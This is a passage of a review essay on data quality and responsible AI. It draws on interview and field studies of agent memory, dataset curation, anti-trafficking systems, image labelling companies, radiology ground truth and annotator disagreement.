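Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, complicate matters further. They often look up documents and keep notes, and those notes become data that influence their next decisions. A data and AI architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent that gave strange responses until someone cleared its corrupted memory and reloaded the code. An audit of the training data would not have found the fault, which was in what the agent had accumulated while working.

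Most methods for checking and documenting datasets are designed for files that stay unchanged long enough to inspect. An agent's memory can change with every task, so a team would also need to record where each note came from and when it went out of date. Participants said no role in their organisations covered this. Only three of the 16 discussed agent memory in any depth, so their accounts are an early warning of a problem that is not yet well documented.

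### Who is responsible, and what help they get

Divided responsibility also came up in ordinary data work. In the automotive interviews, separate teams were responsible for the data sources, the models and the checks, but no role covered the whole process. For example, a sensor team might confirm that its cameras work, an annotation team that its labels follow the instructions, and a modelling team that its loss is low. All three can be right even if the instructions left out something the car will meet on the road, because no one is responsible for checking that the stages work together.

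Newer driving systems make such faults harder to trace. Older ones had separate modules for perceiving the road, planning a route and controlling the car, so an engineer could examine what one module passed to the next. An end-to-end model goes directly from sensor data to driving commands. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, since a wrong turn could come from the camera image, the training data or the model itself. Engineers have to find the cause through experiments, such as comparing two versions of the system. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data showed up as a directional bias in the model's driving.

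A practitioner who worked on pipeline infrastructure at Google gave Qian and colleagues a similar account. The practitioner said that many teams contributed subsets to the training data, and that nobody really reviewed the result because nobody could. The two studies involved different companies and different types of data, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one workplace.

Employers in these accounts spent money on data quality, which doesn't fit the claim that institutions give little help. However, their support tended not to extend across teams. Google had whole teams for infrastructure, tools, data and safety, and its toolmakers were responding to requests from practitioners, but people still described the lack of an easy-to-use tool as a major bottleneck. The car companies also had mature data practices.

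The claim fits universities better, where most of the curators interviewed by Zhao and colleagues worked. The researchers sorted general obstacles into five levels. At the individual level, curators brought assumptions they found hard to see. At the discipline level, their field gave more credit for models than for datasets. At the organisational level, their institutions lacked money and time, and rarely wanted to pay for maintenance after release. At the regulatory level, privacy and copyright rules differed between countries, and few curators had the training to interpret them. The socio-political level covered disputes over what fairness means and who has the power to define it.

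One curator spent two years downloading data by hand because the sources did not allow automated collection or had no suitable interface. Another offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still had trouble finding them. A third could not learn exactly how much annotators earned because the company that supplied them kept the figures confidential. A better-funded university could have helped with some of this, for instance by providing a lawyer or an assistant, but it could not have changed a website's terms or given radiologists more time. Some support has improved, such as when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021.

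Academic safety testers also depended on companies for access to models. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his lab's access for breaking the terms of use. The lab had been generating harmful text, which its safety research required.

Domain experts in low-resource settings seem to have received the least help. The developers interviewed by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan gave them repeatable, standardised tasks and disciplined them for poor data. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* quotes evidently the same study, which describes developers "pursuing surveillance and gamification to discipline workers". Gamification means adding game features, such as points or rankings, to work.

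For these developers, good data meant uniform records from people who followed instructions. The experts had little say in whether these criteria made sense. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers use the term, points out that being recognised as an expert gives a person power. A nurse whom developers regard as a data collector is in a weak position to tell them that a form contains the wrong question. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that domain experts should help create both the datasets and the models. Their evidence consists of developers' accounts of these experts, though, so it doesn't show how the experts themselves saw the work.

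### Whether one standard would be a mistake

A practitioner might defend the lack of a common standard. If data quality means fitness for use, as Wang and Strong argued, a single standard would be wrong for most uses.

Several interviews support this. In Indian public health, the data stewards interviewed by Thakkar and colleagues wanted records that were readable and complete enough for government reports, while machine learning developers wanted many standardised fields and validated labels. A maternal health file without blood and urine results might be adequate for counting visits, but developers found such gaps a serious obstacle to predicting high-risk pregnancies. Both groups were right about what they needed. The same issue arises when a team chooses between including equal numbers from every group and matching real-world proportions. Equal numbers help the team compare a model's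 errors between groups, but one curator in the fairness study pointed out that the model will then have to work in a world that is not balanced.

The lack of universal quality criteria is a minor problem. It is more serious when a team has no criteria for a stated use, because a team that knows what its data are for should be able to say what would make the data unacceptable.

One participant in the 2026 interviews, who worked on large language models, accepted training text only if it had clear legal permission, such as a permissive licence or a contract. This criterion was explicit but difficult to check across an enormous amount of text. Another participant, who analysed data from vehicle fleets, had records of about 10,000 crashes. The most severe crashes were missing because the impact destroys the recording equipment. The participant estimated that the missing 10% accounted for 95%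 of fatal accidents. A general check for empty fields in the 10,000 records would not reveal this gap. To find it, someone has to ask whether the data cover the situations in which the car must protect people. Gopinath and colleagues propose that every dataset should come with evidence for the particular claim it supports, but they have not tested whether this leads to better systems.

Other teams seem to lack criteria even when their purpose is fairly clear. One practitioner at Google said that people working on safety data could not agree on criteria, let alone apply them at scale. Model developers there thought their needs were too specialised for a common tool, but their answers overlapped when Qian and colleagues asked what they needed. Six of the ten wanted summaries of a dataset's main features, four wanted to keep text within toxicity limits and three wanted to check the distribution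 of text lengths. This overlap weakens the argument that every project is unique, but it does not show that the practitioners agreed about quality, because two teams can use the same toxicity score and set very different limits.

Some apparent disagreements about quality arise because nobody has stated the purpose precisely. Safety testers were unsure how to classify an answer that went along with a dangerous request but gave useless information. The answer is a failure if the test is meant to show whether a model refuses such requests, but it may be harmless if the test is meant to show whether the model could help someone cause injury. A one-sentence statement of purpose would settle many of these cases.

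Two curators may both want a fair dataset for the same hiring tool and still disagree about what fairness requires, because they hold different values. A participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues said that some people praised the definition of fairness in the participant's dataset while others thought it was terrible. Written criteria would not settle such a disagreement, but they can show users which view the curators took, and users who disagree can look elsewhere.

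None of the five studies directly tested how often criteria are missing for a stated use. Researchers could test this by giving several practitioners the same dataset and written purpose, asking each separately whether to accept the data, and comparing their decisions and reasons. If the practitioners mostly agreed, the lack of a common definition in the interviews would matter much less than it appears to.

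## How data choices come to define responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the usual name for the principles and procedures that organisations adopt to keep AI fair, private, transparent and accountable. In the common picture, a company adopts principles, builds a product and then checks the product against them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that a team settles part of the matter earlier, when it decides what data may stand for what. Their argument has three premises:

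1. Choices of category, proxy label and ground truth decide which harms a dataset can represent.
2. Teams usually treat these choices as technical.
3. Ethics review comes later and examines the finished system.

If all three are true, reviewers will mostly find harms visible in the data, and a system without those harms will count as "responsible".

### How well the premises hold

In a car-loan project that never launched, the choice of proxy determined who counted as a good sales lead. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork at a large American internet company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it hoped to send dealers better leads. Staff first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. Few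 dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of people and only as ranges. Because market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

Under the first definition, someone with a score of 480 would go to whichever dealer was most likely to lend. Under the second, the company might never send that person's details to a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. An accuracy audit of the second model would count this as a correct rejection. The first definition, however, copies any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas say that the better choice depends on which concern matters more. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. It based its decision on the data it had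 and the cost of getting more. The company halted the project when the model could not separate people near the threshold.

It is less clear that teams see such choices as purely technical. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. Participants were often flexible about whether a model predicted the right thing and stricter about how well it predicted. One used an area under the curve of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Another had adopted the usual accuracy metric for automated essay scoring, then found that the more accurate model never gave the top mark, which some students made dozens of attempts to get. But a participant who worked on a maths tutoring platform advised against collecting more test scores because tests take time away from lessons, which is an ethical reason whether or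 not the participant would have called it one.

Ethics review sometimes comes early in development. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) classified 226 responsible-AI tools by the stage of development they address. Only 36.3% came with evidence that their creators had checked their usability or effectiveness. About half of these validated tools covered data collection, but only 32.9% covered problem formulation and 17.1% covered whether an AI system was worth building. Teams can therefore find help with checking a sample more easily than with deciding what to predict.

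*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that put the ethical questions first. The team had planned to detect human trafficking in online escort advertisements. After working with survivor-led organisations, they decided instead to build a tool that helps survivors preserve evidence. The sequence described in this argument is therefore common, but a determined team can avoid it if it has the time and is willing to drop its original plan.

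### Fourteen interviews about trafficking

Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose to study AI used against human trafficking, a field where most people share a social goal but still disagree about what responsible work requires. Profit is a less obvious explanation for these disagreements than it is when a technology company ignores its own principles. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern these systems, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They found six participants through professional connections, five through referrals from other participants and three through desk research.

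The researchers interviewed no survivors and did not watch anyone build or use a system, so their evidence consists of professionals' own accounts.

They group the accounts into four "moral economies", which are shared outlooks on what counts as good work and what counts as harm. A person can hold more than one.

| Outlook | Main worry | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, agency and safety | Data may endanger the person they describe | A researcher at an international organisation does not share victim-assistance records with law enforcement |
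| Hidden exploitation and evidence | Exploitation may go unnoticed | An investigator looks for anomalies across visa, travel, address and financial records |
| Risk, commerce and compliance | A company may face legal, financial or reputational trouble | A platform rates supply chains as low, medium or high risk |
| Authority, validity and representation | Data may misdescribe people or leave out their knowledge | The same researcher warns that recorded cases show how many people received help, which may differ from how many were exploited |

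### The same data as danger and as evidence

Participants N and E contrast most sharply. N's organisation developed a chatbot that informs and supports people who may be exploited. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts and doesn't collect IP addresses, which could help someone trace a user's internet connection. Sessions reset after two hours of inactivity, a button lets users leave quickly, and contracts limit what outside suppliers may keep.

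E develops investigative technology at a private company, combining network traffic, advertising data, and public and closed sources. E took data protection law to mean keeping the collected data secure, and thought that privacy should give way when people are being exploited. E collects data in order to trace people, while N sees the ability to trace someone as a danger.

Both choices affect what anyone can learn later. Without accounts, N's organisation can't easily tell whether ten sessions came from ten people or one person who returned ten times, so it will struggle to show how many people it has helped. E's records can connect one person's traces across many sources, even if that person is not a victim or does not want to be found.

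A support service and an investigation have different purposes, so data fit for one would differ from data fit for the other anyway, and this contrast alone does not prove that a moral outlook drives data choices. A better comparison is between E and K, a researcher who builds analytical tools for police and border agencies. K agreed that linking personal data helps investigators, but judged that identifying individuals made the system far riskier, and accepted weaker investigations for the sake of human rights. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic training and experience in several settings made the difference. This is plausible but rests on very few people. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also inferred participants' outlooks from what they stressed, so explaining that emphasis by outlook would require a separate measure of outlook.

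### How responsibility becomes quality control

E's procedure for responsible AI was to "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of the data's provenance. These checks are useful, since a wrong link could send the police to the wrong person. But Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that the procedure narrows responsibility to whether the outputs are reliable, and leaves out whether anyone should have collected the data or used the categories at all.

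Suppose a system links 1,000 escort advertisements to named people, and an audit finds that 990 of the links are correct, so the system scores 99%. The score would be the same even if 700 of those people were sex workers who work by choice, because it measures only whether the names are right. Fixing the other ten links would raise the score to 100% and identify ten more people, even if the police had no reason to know who they were. Checking which advertisements involve trafficking would require a reliable ground truth, and experts disagree about that.

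Values can narrow in this way without bad intent. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes fieldwork with a Finnish AI ethics start-up that helped create a public register of AI systems in Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with several principles and settled on transparency, expecting it to make the others possible. It then had to find something concrete that developers and city governments would agree to do, and transparency came to mean that developers reported information about their own systems. Moats considers some narrowing inevitable and asks how easily people can reverse it and whether complaints from outsiders can change it. An accuracy audit is weak by that standard, because a sex worker whom the system had correctly identified could object to the category itself and the audit would record no error.

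### Where concerns get lost

Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace concerns through four moments. Someone notices a possible harm (perception), decides how much it matters (judgement), tries to address it (action) and, if that works, builds the response into the system or its rules (materialisation). People can move back and forth between these moments.

In one case, a concern about harm did shape the final tool. B, a computing researcher, helped develop a tool that screens workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline practitioners supported storing photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers decided that the harm photographs could do to workers outweighed this benefit, so they left the photographs out. As a result, the tool holds no photographs that later users could leak or misuse. The case also complicates the usual advice to follow domain experts, because here the developers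 overruled them. The study didn't include interviews with workers, so it can't show whether they would have agreed with the developers or the practitioners.

Other concerns got lost along the way:

- **Perception.** The interviewer asked A, an investigator, whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. A had little to say. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that A's outlook made the concern hard to articulate, though A may simply have wanted to avoid the subject in a recorded interview.
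- **Judgement.** H, who worked on supply-chain software, cared about social goals but said that revenue had to come first.
- **Action.** D wanted to spend time with the intended users of a tool for assessing forced-labour risk at sea, but the fellowship offered no resources, connections or mandate for it. L, a software engineer, thought that ethics was a matter for whoever applies a technology.
- **Materialisation.** F described tools that organisations stopped maintaining after staff left.

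These losses call for different remedies. D needed money, which ethics training would not have provided, while A might not have considered profiling even with a larger budget. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also recommend recording what a team chose not to collect, link or infer. A reviewer who saw only the finished database would not know what B had decided about photographs.

### What has changed in industry

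A much larger body of evidence covers ordinary technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review.

Comparisons of earlier and later studies suggest that developers have become more aware of responsible AI. Many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, while participants in later studies could usually explain why these mattered. Most of the comparisons involve different people, so the change could partly reflect who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking AI ethics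 seriously. In all of these studies, however, participants may just have learned what they are expected to say.

Testing for bias has become more routine. Earlier studies describe individuals who did it on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. Some teams now look for bias while they are still formulating the problem, which is evidence against the premise that ethics always comes later.

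More than 120 of the papers reported that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. For example, some tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, which often fails because other columns carry much of the same information. A similar number of papers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Teams were understaffed and had to fit their evaluations into product developers' schedules, which left time for only superficial checks.

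Work with people outside the development team has improved less than awareness has. Some companies have revised annotators' pay and support, but annotators still have few ways to challenge instructions they think are biased, and their working conditions make objecting harder. Domain experts remain hard to recruit, and in healthcare, privacy rules can stop developers from showing clinicians the data they need to see. Companies consult users more often than before, but typically after settling the main features.

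Deng and colleagues found that existing tools focus too much on model outputs and give little support for formulating problems, choosing datasets or annotating data. A company can therefore add jobs, tests and forms and still keep its original proxy. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, similarly finds that remedies are narrowly technical even though the barriers run through whole organisations.

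The review can't show how often this happens, because the figure of 120 counts papers rather than companies with the problem. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only three observed and questioned people as they worked and two ran controlled experiments. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and few covered generative AI, so the findings may not apply to the companies that build the largest current models.

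### Other explanations for the gap

Researchers have argued for years about why practice falls short of principle. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offered five explanations, ranging from a divide between disciplines to an overabundance of tools. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question the idea of a gap. They found that principles and practices in three start-ups were intertwined and changed over time. They are right that picturing a gap between two fixed sides can mislead, but the word is still useful when an organisation breaks a promise that outsiders can check.

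Commercial incentives explain much about who gets involved in AI development. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. One interviewee had identified serious risks to vulnerable people and found that managers cared only about the bad press.

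But profit can't be the whole explanation. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) found a gap between principles and practices in 22 interviews about the BBC, a public broadcaster. An adviser in the trafficking study said that the real customer of a non-profit project is its donor. A charity may therefore feel pressure to collect data that pleases its funder.

**Weak authority** explains why people fail to act on concerns they already have. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 44% of practitioners said the development team helped decide whom to consult, while 14% said an ethics owner did. Nearly all the interviewees said management had set their system's objective. This explanation fits D's case well but E's less well, since E had a procedure and saw no reason to collect less.

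If organisations used ethics as publicity, they would create committees and forms that leave the product unchanged. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and compare it with the personnel procedures that American employers adopted in response to anti-discrimination law. F complained that people in the trafficking field used words like "accountability" to win funding. But publicity doesn't explain N's chatbot well, because its designers gave up data that could have helped them personalise its support.

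Lack of individual skill is easier to test by experiment. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's maths performance. They randomly gave some engineers a training sample with realistic selection problems and others a sample without them. Two further groups got the flawed sample and a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a plain guide to correcting the bias.

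Flawed data caused most of the bias, though engineers' skill also mattered. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. The researchers had already decided what the programs should predict, so the experiment doesn't show whether better training would lead engineers to choose a better proxy.

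### What evidence would separate the explanations

A similar experiment could test whether moral outlook matters. Researchers could measure the outlooks of investigators and support workers, then give everyone the same purpose, records, budget and authority, and ask which fields they would keep. If their choices still differed by outlook, neither money nor rank could easily explain the difference. Guerdan and colleagues used a simpler version of this method. They gave data scientists an invented scenario with several outcomes to choose from, showed them how well a model predicted each one, and asked them to reconsider.

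The other explanations need different tests. A company could study authority by letting reviewers in randomly chosen teams veto a proxy label and checking whether those teams ended up with different labels from the other teams. Researchers could study incentives by following a team through a change of funder. Internal records would show whether ethics reviews had ever changed a decision, which would help distinguish real oversight from publicity. Researchers could study skill by training some engineers in choosing what to predict and comparing their proxies with those of untrained colleagues.

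Several explanations may be true of the same project. An observer present when a team drops a field or settles on a label could help distinguish these explanations by recording who objected, what the alternatives were and who decided.

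## Field studies of cleaning and labelling

A few researchers have observed people making such decisions. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, whom it usually paid by the picture. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images, for a total of 24 interviews.

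They chose companies with a clear chain of command so that they could trace a labelling decision back to a person, and they expected to find tensions over power there. Both the choice and the expectation made hierarchy easier to find than it might be elsewhere.

### One face, from email to file

In one project in Sofia, a local computer vision company wanted faces labelled for a facial recognition model. The pictures resembled everyday phone photos, including selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat.

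The client emailed instructions for labelling the pictures. Annotators had to draw a box around every face and choose a sex, an age group and an ethnicity. The age groups were 0–2, 2–16, 16–65 and over 65, so a sixteen-year-old fitted two of them. The ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". People from the Middle East had no separate category, although nearly all the annotators came from there. The instructions that Miceli and colleagues reproduce include no rule for either case.

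Eva, the company's founder, gave the project to Ali, an annotator who also briefed the others and checked their boxes. The visiting researcher looked at one of the faces and remarked that it would be hard to tell whether the person was over 65. Ali was surprised and zoomed in on the area around the eyes, probably to point out wrinkles that the researcher could barely see, and said, "Everything is clear!" The annotators had asked him no questions about the project, which he took as evidence that it was easy. He also remembered the adult age group as starting at 15, a year lower than in the email.

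Eva said the company would have asked the client immediately if an annotator had been unsure, and that "we usually obey everything that they say". Ali reviewed the work, Eva did the final check, and the company delivered the labels. Miceli and colleagues found that neither company kept a record of who had taken part in such decisions or what criteria they had used. The client's file doesn't show that the age group assigned to that face was in doubt, and the doubt is known only because a researcher wrote it down.

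### Who settles a doubt

Annotators in Buenos Aires did pass their doubts up the hierarchy. Elisabeth, who reviewed other people's labels, said she took questions she couldn't answer to her team leader, who took them to a quality analyst, who took them to the client. On an earlier project she had been certain of her own interpretation until the client said it was wrong, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

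She may have been, since the client knew what the product was for and she didn't. But this procedure can't distinguish a client who corrects a misreading from one who insists on a bad category. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies and the outside managers said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects.

The habit persisted even when a client left the categories open. A large Argentine corporation was testing several labelling companies by asking each to count the vehicles entering a petrol station on video. Six people in Buenos Aires started on the first hour of footage and soon lost count. They agreed on five categories (cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans) and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they worked. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Nati, the quality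 analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted only one category, so nobody checked the count, and Nati said the client would not pay for a second count. The number of SUVs thus depended on one person's attention and on a definition the team made up partway through the video.

Miceli and colleagues interpret these findings through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people come to accept as natural. They have strong evidence that categories were imposed on annotators but weaker evidence that annotators found them natural, at least in Sofia, where several had limited English and gave simplified answers. An annotator who calls a task easy may mean that the categories are obviously right, or that the instructions are short and the deadline is close. Some said they preferred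 clear instructions and fewer categories because they had so little time.

Other teams design their labels more flexibly. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller and colleagues, 2021) studied labelling teams that included domain experts and found three patterns. As Guerdan and colleagues summarise them, principled teams write their guidelines before anyone labels anything, iterative teams revise them during the work, and improvisational teams treat labelling as open-ended. The petrol station count was close to improvisational. An iterative team would have revised the age groups after seeing the first sixteen-year-old, and someone would then have had to go back over the faces already labelled. This evidence comes from interviews with fifteen data scientists, so it describes how teams say they work.

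Miceli and colleagues also draw on Passi and Jackson, who studied data scientists and called their central skill "data vision", the ability to combine formal methods with judgement about the case at hand. Passi and Jackson treat discretion as part of doing the job well, whereas much of the earlier research on labelling treated annotators' judgement as a source of bias. Data scientists and annotators both have to decide how to classify unclear cases, but only data scientists tend to get credit for it.

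### Curators who leave no trace

In archives, curators can remove the evidence of their judgement by following professional standards, without any pressure from a client. Thomer and colleagues used interviews and the tickets in which curators log their tasks to study curators at the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), an American archive with data from more than 16,000 social science studies. They cite a 2019 study by Plantin, who found that curators deliberately make themselves and their work invisible to later users by producing data to professional standards.

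Curators at the archive documented so much of their work that they felt hypervisible to their managers. The archive therefore has a record of many decisions that its users never see, whereas the company in Sofia had no such record to share.

In *Invisible Data Curation Practices*, Sporsem, Hatling and Mikalsen (2021) worked with three organisations that manage buildings in Molde, Norway. They interviewed three managers and followed four janitors for four hours each. The managers said up-to-date records were crucial for planning maintenance and budgets. The janitors were supposed to supply many of these records but had no professional standards, guidelines or training for doing so, and nobody had explained what the data were for. Sporsem and colleagues compare this to the way a company treats a sensor.

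The janitors seldom recorded small repairs. "No one uses that information," one said about replacing a light bulb, though managers described such data as incredibly useful. One of the organisations let janitors upload photographs from their phones to make recording easier, but this did not help. One janitor agreed that taking a picture was easy and said he forgot because it was not important.

Some of the best data were outside the official system. One janitor kept an Excel list of every ventilation filter in his buildings. The official system had the same information, but he would have had to open each unit's entry to place his annual order, so he updated his own list instead. Another janitor kept using old paper forms for a firefighting system because, unlike the digital checklist, they had a comment field for unusual events.

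Closer monitoring made matters worse. Janitors often inspected equipment while they were in a building for another job. After one janitor's colleague had to start scanning tags to prove when he had done each inspection, he drove back to buildings he had already checked to scan the tags, so the timestamps could be later than the inspections. Other janitors then hid their inspection work from managers to avoid the same treatment.

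None of this involved AI, but a model trained on the official records to predict repairs would underestimate how often light bulbs fail. Sporsem and colleagues think janitors record more and better data when they know its purpose. That is plausible, but sixteen hours with four people is weak evidence for it.

### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

Hospital staff can face the consequences of labels that other people made years earlier. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed the radiology department of a major American hospital, which they call Urbanside, from January to November 2019. The department was deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. They followed 23 managers, all physicians, most of whom still read scans daily or weekly.

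The managers first looked at the developers' figures, which showed that each tool had scored highly on standard measures such as the area under the curve, measured against ground truth labels from qualified experts. The department then tried the five tools in internal pilots, and none met expectations. To find out why, the managers examined the labels used to calculate the scores.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' findings by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the part of an expert's knowledge that fits in a record, such as the word "malignant". Know-how is the practical skill of reaching that conclusion, including knowing what to compare, what to doubt and when to ask for another test. Radiologists rely on know-how because a single image often leaves them uncertain. The tools had learned only from the recorded conclusions.

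Three of the tools show how the labels and the practice came apart.

| Tool | What it does | How radiologists work | Can a further test settle a doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Marks abnormal regions on one mammogram as malignant or benign | They combine many sources of medical information | Often: more imaging, a biopsy or long-term records |
| Bone age | Estimates a child's skeletal age from one hand X-ray | They compare the X-ray with a medical atlas, and atlases and methods vary | Rarely |
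| Brain tumour | Outlines three regions of a tumour from four MRI sequences | They choose a method to suit the exam, and methods give inconsistent results | Rarely |

Bone age is the clearest case. Suppose one radiologist compares an X-ray with her atlas and reads an age of 10 years, while a colleague with a different atlas reads 10 years and 9 months. If the developers use the first reading as ground truth, a tool that gives 10 years has no error and one that gives 10 years and 9 months is off by nine months. Both answers have been compared only with a radiologist's opinion, and even the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another occasion. If a hospital that uses the second atlas buys the first tool, its doctors will disagree with the tool from the first day, although the published accuracy figure is correct.

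Mammography is different because a biopsy can show that a reading was wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that American radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. Developers who took their labels only from first readings would copy those misses into the ground truth. Using biopsies and later records could avoid many of these errors, but the dataset would take longer and cost more to build.

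The study covers only one hospital, and the managers reached their explanation by reasoning about the tools, without testing it. A tool can also perform worse than expected for reasons unrelated to its labels, such as different scanners or sicker patients. A hospital could test the explanation by labelling a sample of its own scans twice, once by the developers' method and once by its own. If a tool scores well against the first set of labels and badly against the second, the labels are the likely cause. If it scores badly against both, the scanners or the patients are more likely causes.

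The weakness the managers noticed isn't specific to that test or to the models of 2019, because a score measures only agreement with the labels. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to go beyond the performance report and find out what was used as the ground truth.

### When people check a machine's labels

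*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes a shift from people writing labels to checking labels that a model has proposed. It also reports that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the mental effort to disagree.

Agreement between annotators can be weaker evidence that a label is correct when they are checking a model's suggestions. Suppose a model labels 1,000 faces and gets 100 wrong, and each of two checkers independently confirms 70% of the wrong labels. Both will confirm about 49 of them (100 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the file will show that two people approved each one. Without the suggestions, both checkers would have had to make the same mistake on their own. A team can estimate the effect by giving some annotators the same faces with the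 suggestions hidden.

Munir and colleagues say that this arrangement effectively takes people out of the loop, which is more than their evidence supports. They cite seven papers for the shift and six for the tendency to confirm, but they don't estimate how many projects work this way or how large the effect is. Their selection probably favoured critics of current practice, because a paper could pass the first keyword filter just by using a term such as "epistemic justice" or "invisible work". They also left out journals and unreviewed preprints.

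Machine suggestions can also improve a dataset. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on accounts from ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They said AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, though some found the AI's errors harder to explain. A team that checks a model's labels might therefore end up with fewer mistakes overall but be less likely to notice those that remain.

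### Telling error from difference

Munir and colleagues want teams to treat disagreement as a "high-fidelity signal" of people's different experiences. But disagreement is often just error, because people get tired, skim the instructions or click the wrong button, and keeping every careless click would not make a dataset fairer.

Harvey and colleagues separate the cases by five sources of trouble, which they identify from their interviews and a review of 132 publications. Each source needs a different response. The examples here apply their scheme to the face project in Sofia.

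| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | Someone labels a forty-year-old man "boy" | Give feedback or retrain |
| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer | A sixteen-year-old fits two age groups | Rewrite the age groups |
| Impossibility: the data do not settle the answer | A photograph cannot show whether a woman is 64 or 66 | Find her date of birth or leave the item out |
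| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or beliefs | Annotators choose different keywords for a family portrait | Say in the instructions whose view the label should express |
| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work | A chatbot writes keywords that were meant to come from people | Replace the annotator |

Some labels are plainly wrong even when nobody knows the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels a photograph of a tree as a strawberry. You can reject that label without knowing the species. This limits arguments such as *Position* (2026), whose full title says that every ground truth is a human construction. People invented the category "tree", but once a team has agreed to use it, labelling a tree as a strawberry is a mistake.

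For less obvious cases, a team can check test-retest reliability by asking annotators to label the same items again later. Suppose two annotators disagree about 20 faces out of 100. If each gives the same answer as before on 19 of those 20, they probably weren't being careless. If each changes about half of their answers, they were probably guessing. Someone who has misunderstood a rule may repeat the same wrong answer, so the team also has to ask for reasons and compare them with the written instructions. If one annotator broke a clear rule, the disagreement is an error. If the rule allows both answers, the team should fix the rule and relabel. If both annotators understood the rule and differ because they hold different values, the disagreement is legitimate.

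Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported a test-retest check. They also cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement more often means that the instructions are unclear or that the question can't be answered from the data, and rejecting the work fixes neither problem.

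Trying to raise agreement between annotators can also damage the data. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. People in the transcripts kept interrupting each other, and the annotators could not agree on whether to label an exchange once or three times. The team switched to labelling longer stretches of text, which raised agreement. Three references to a woman wanting sex then counted as one, although the interviewee knew that repetition makes such a remark more powerful.

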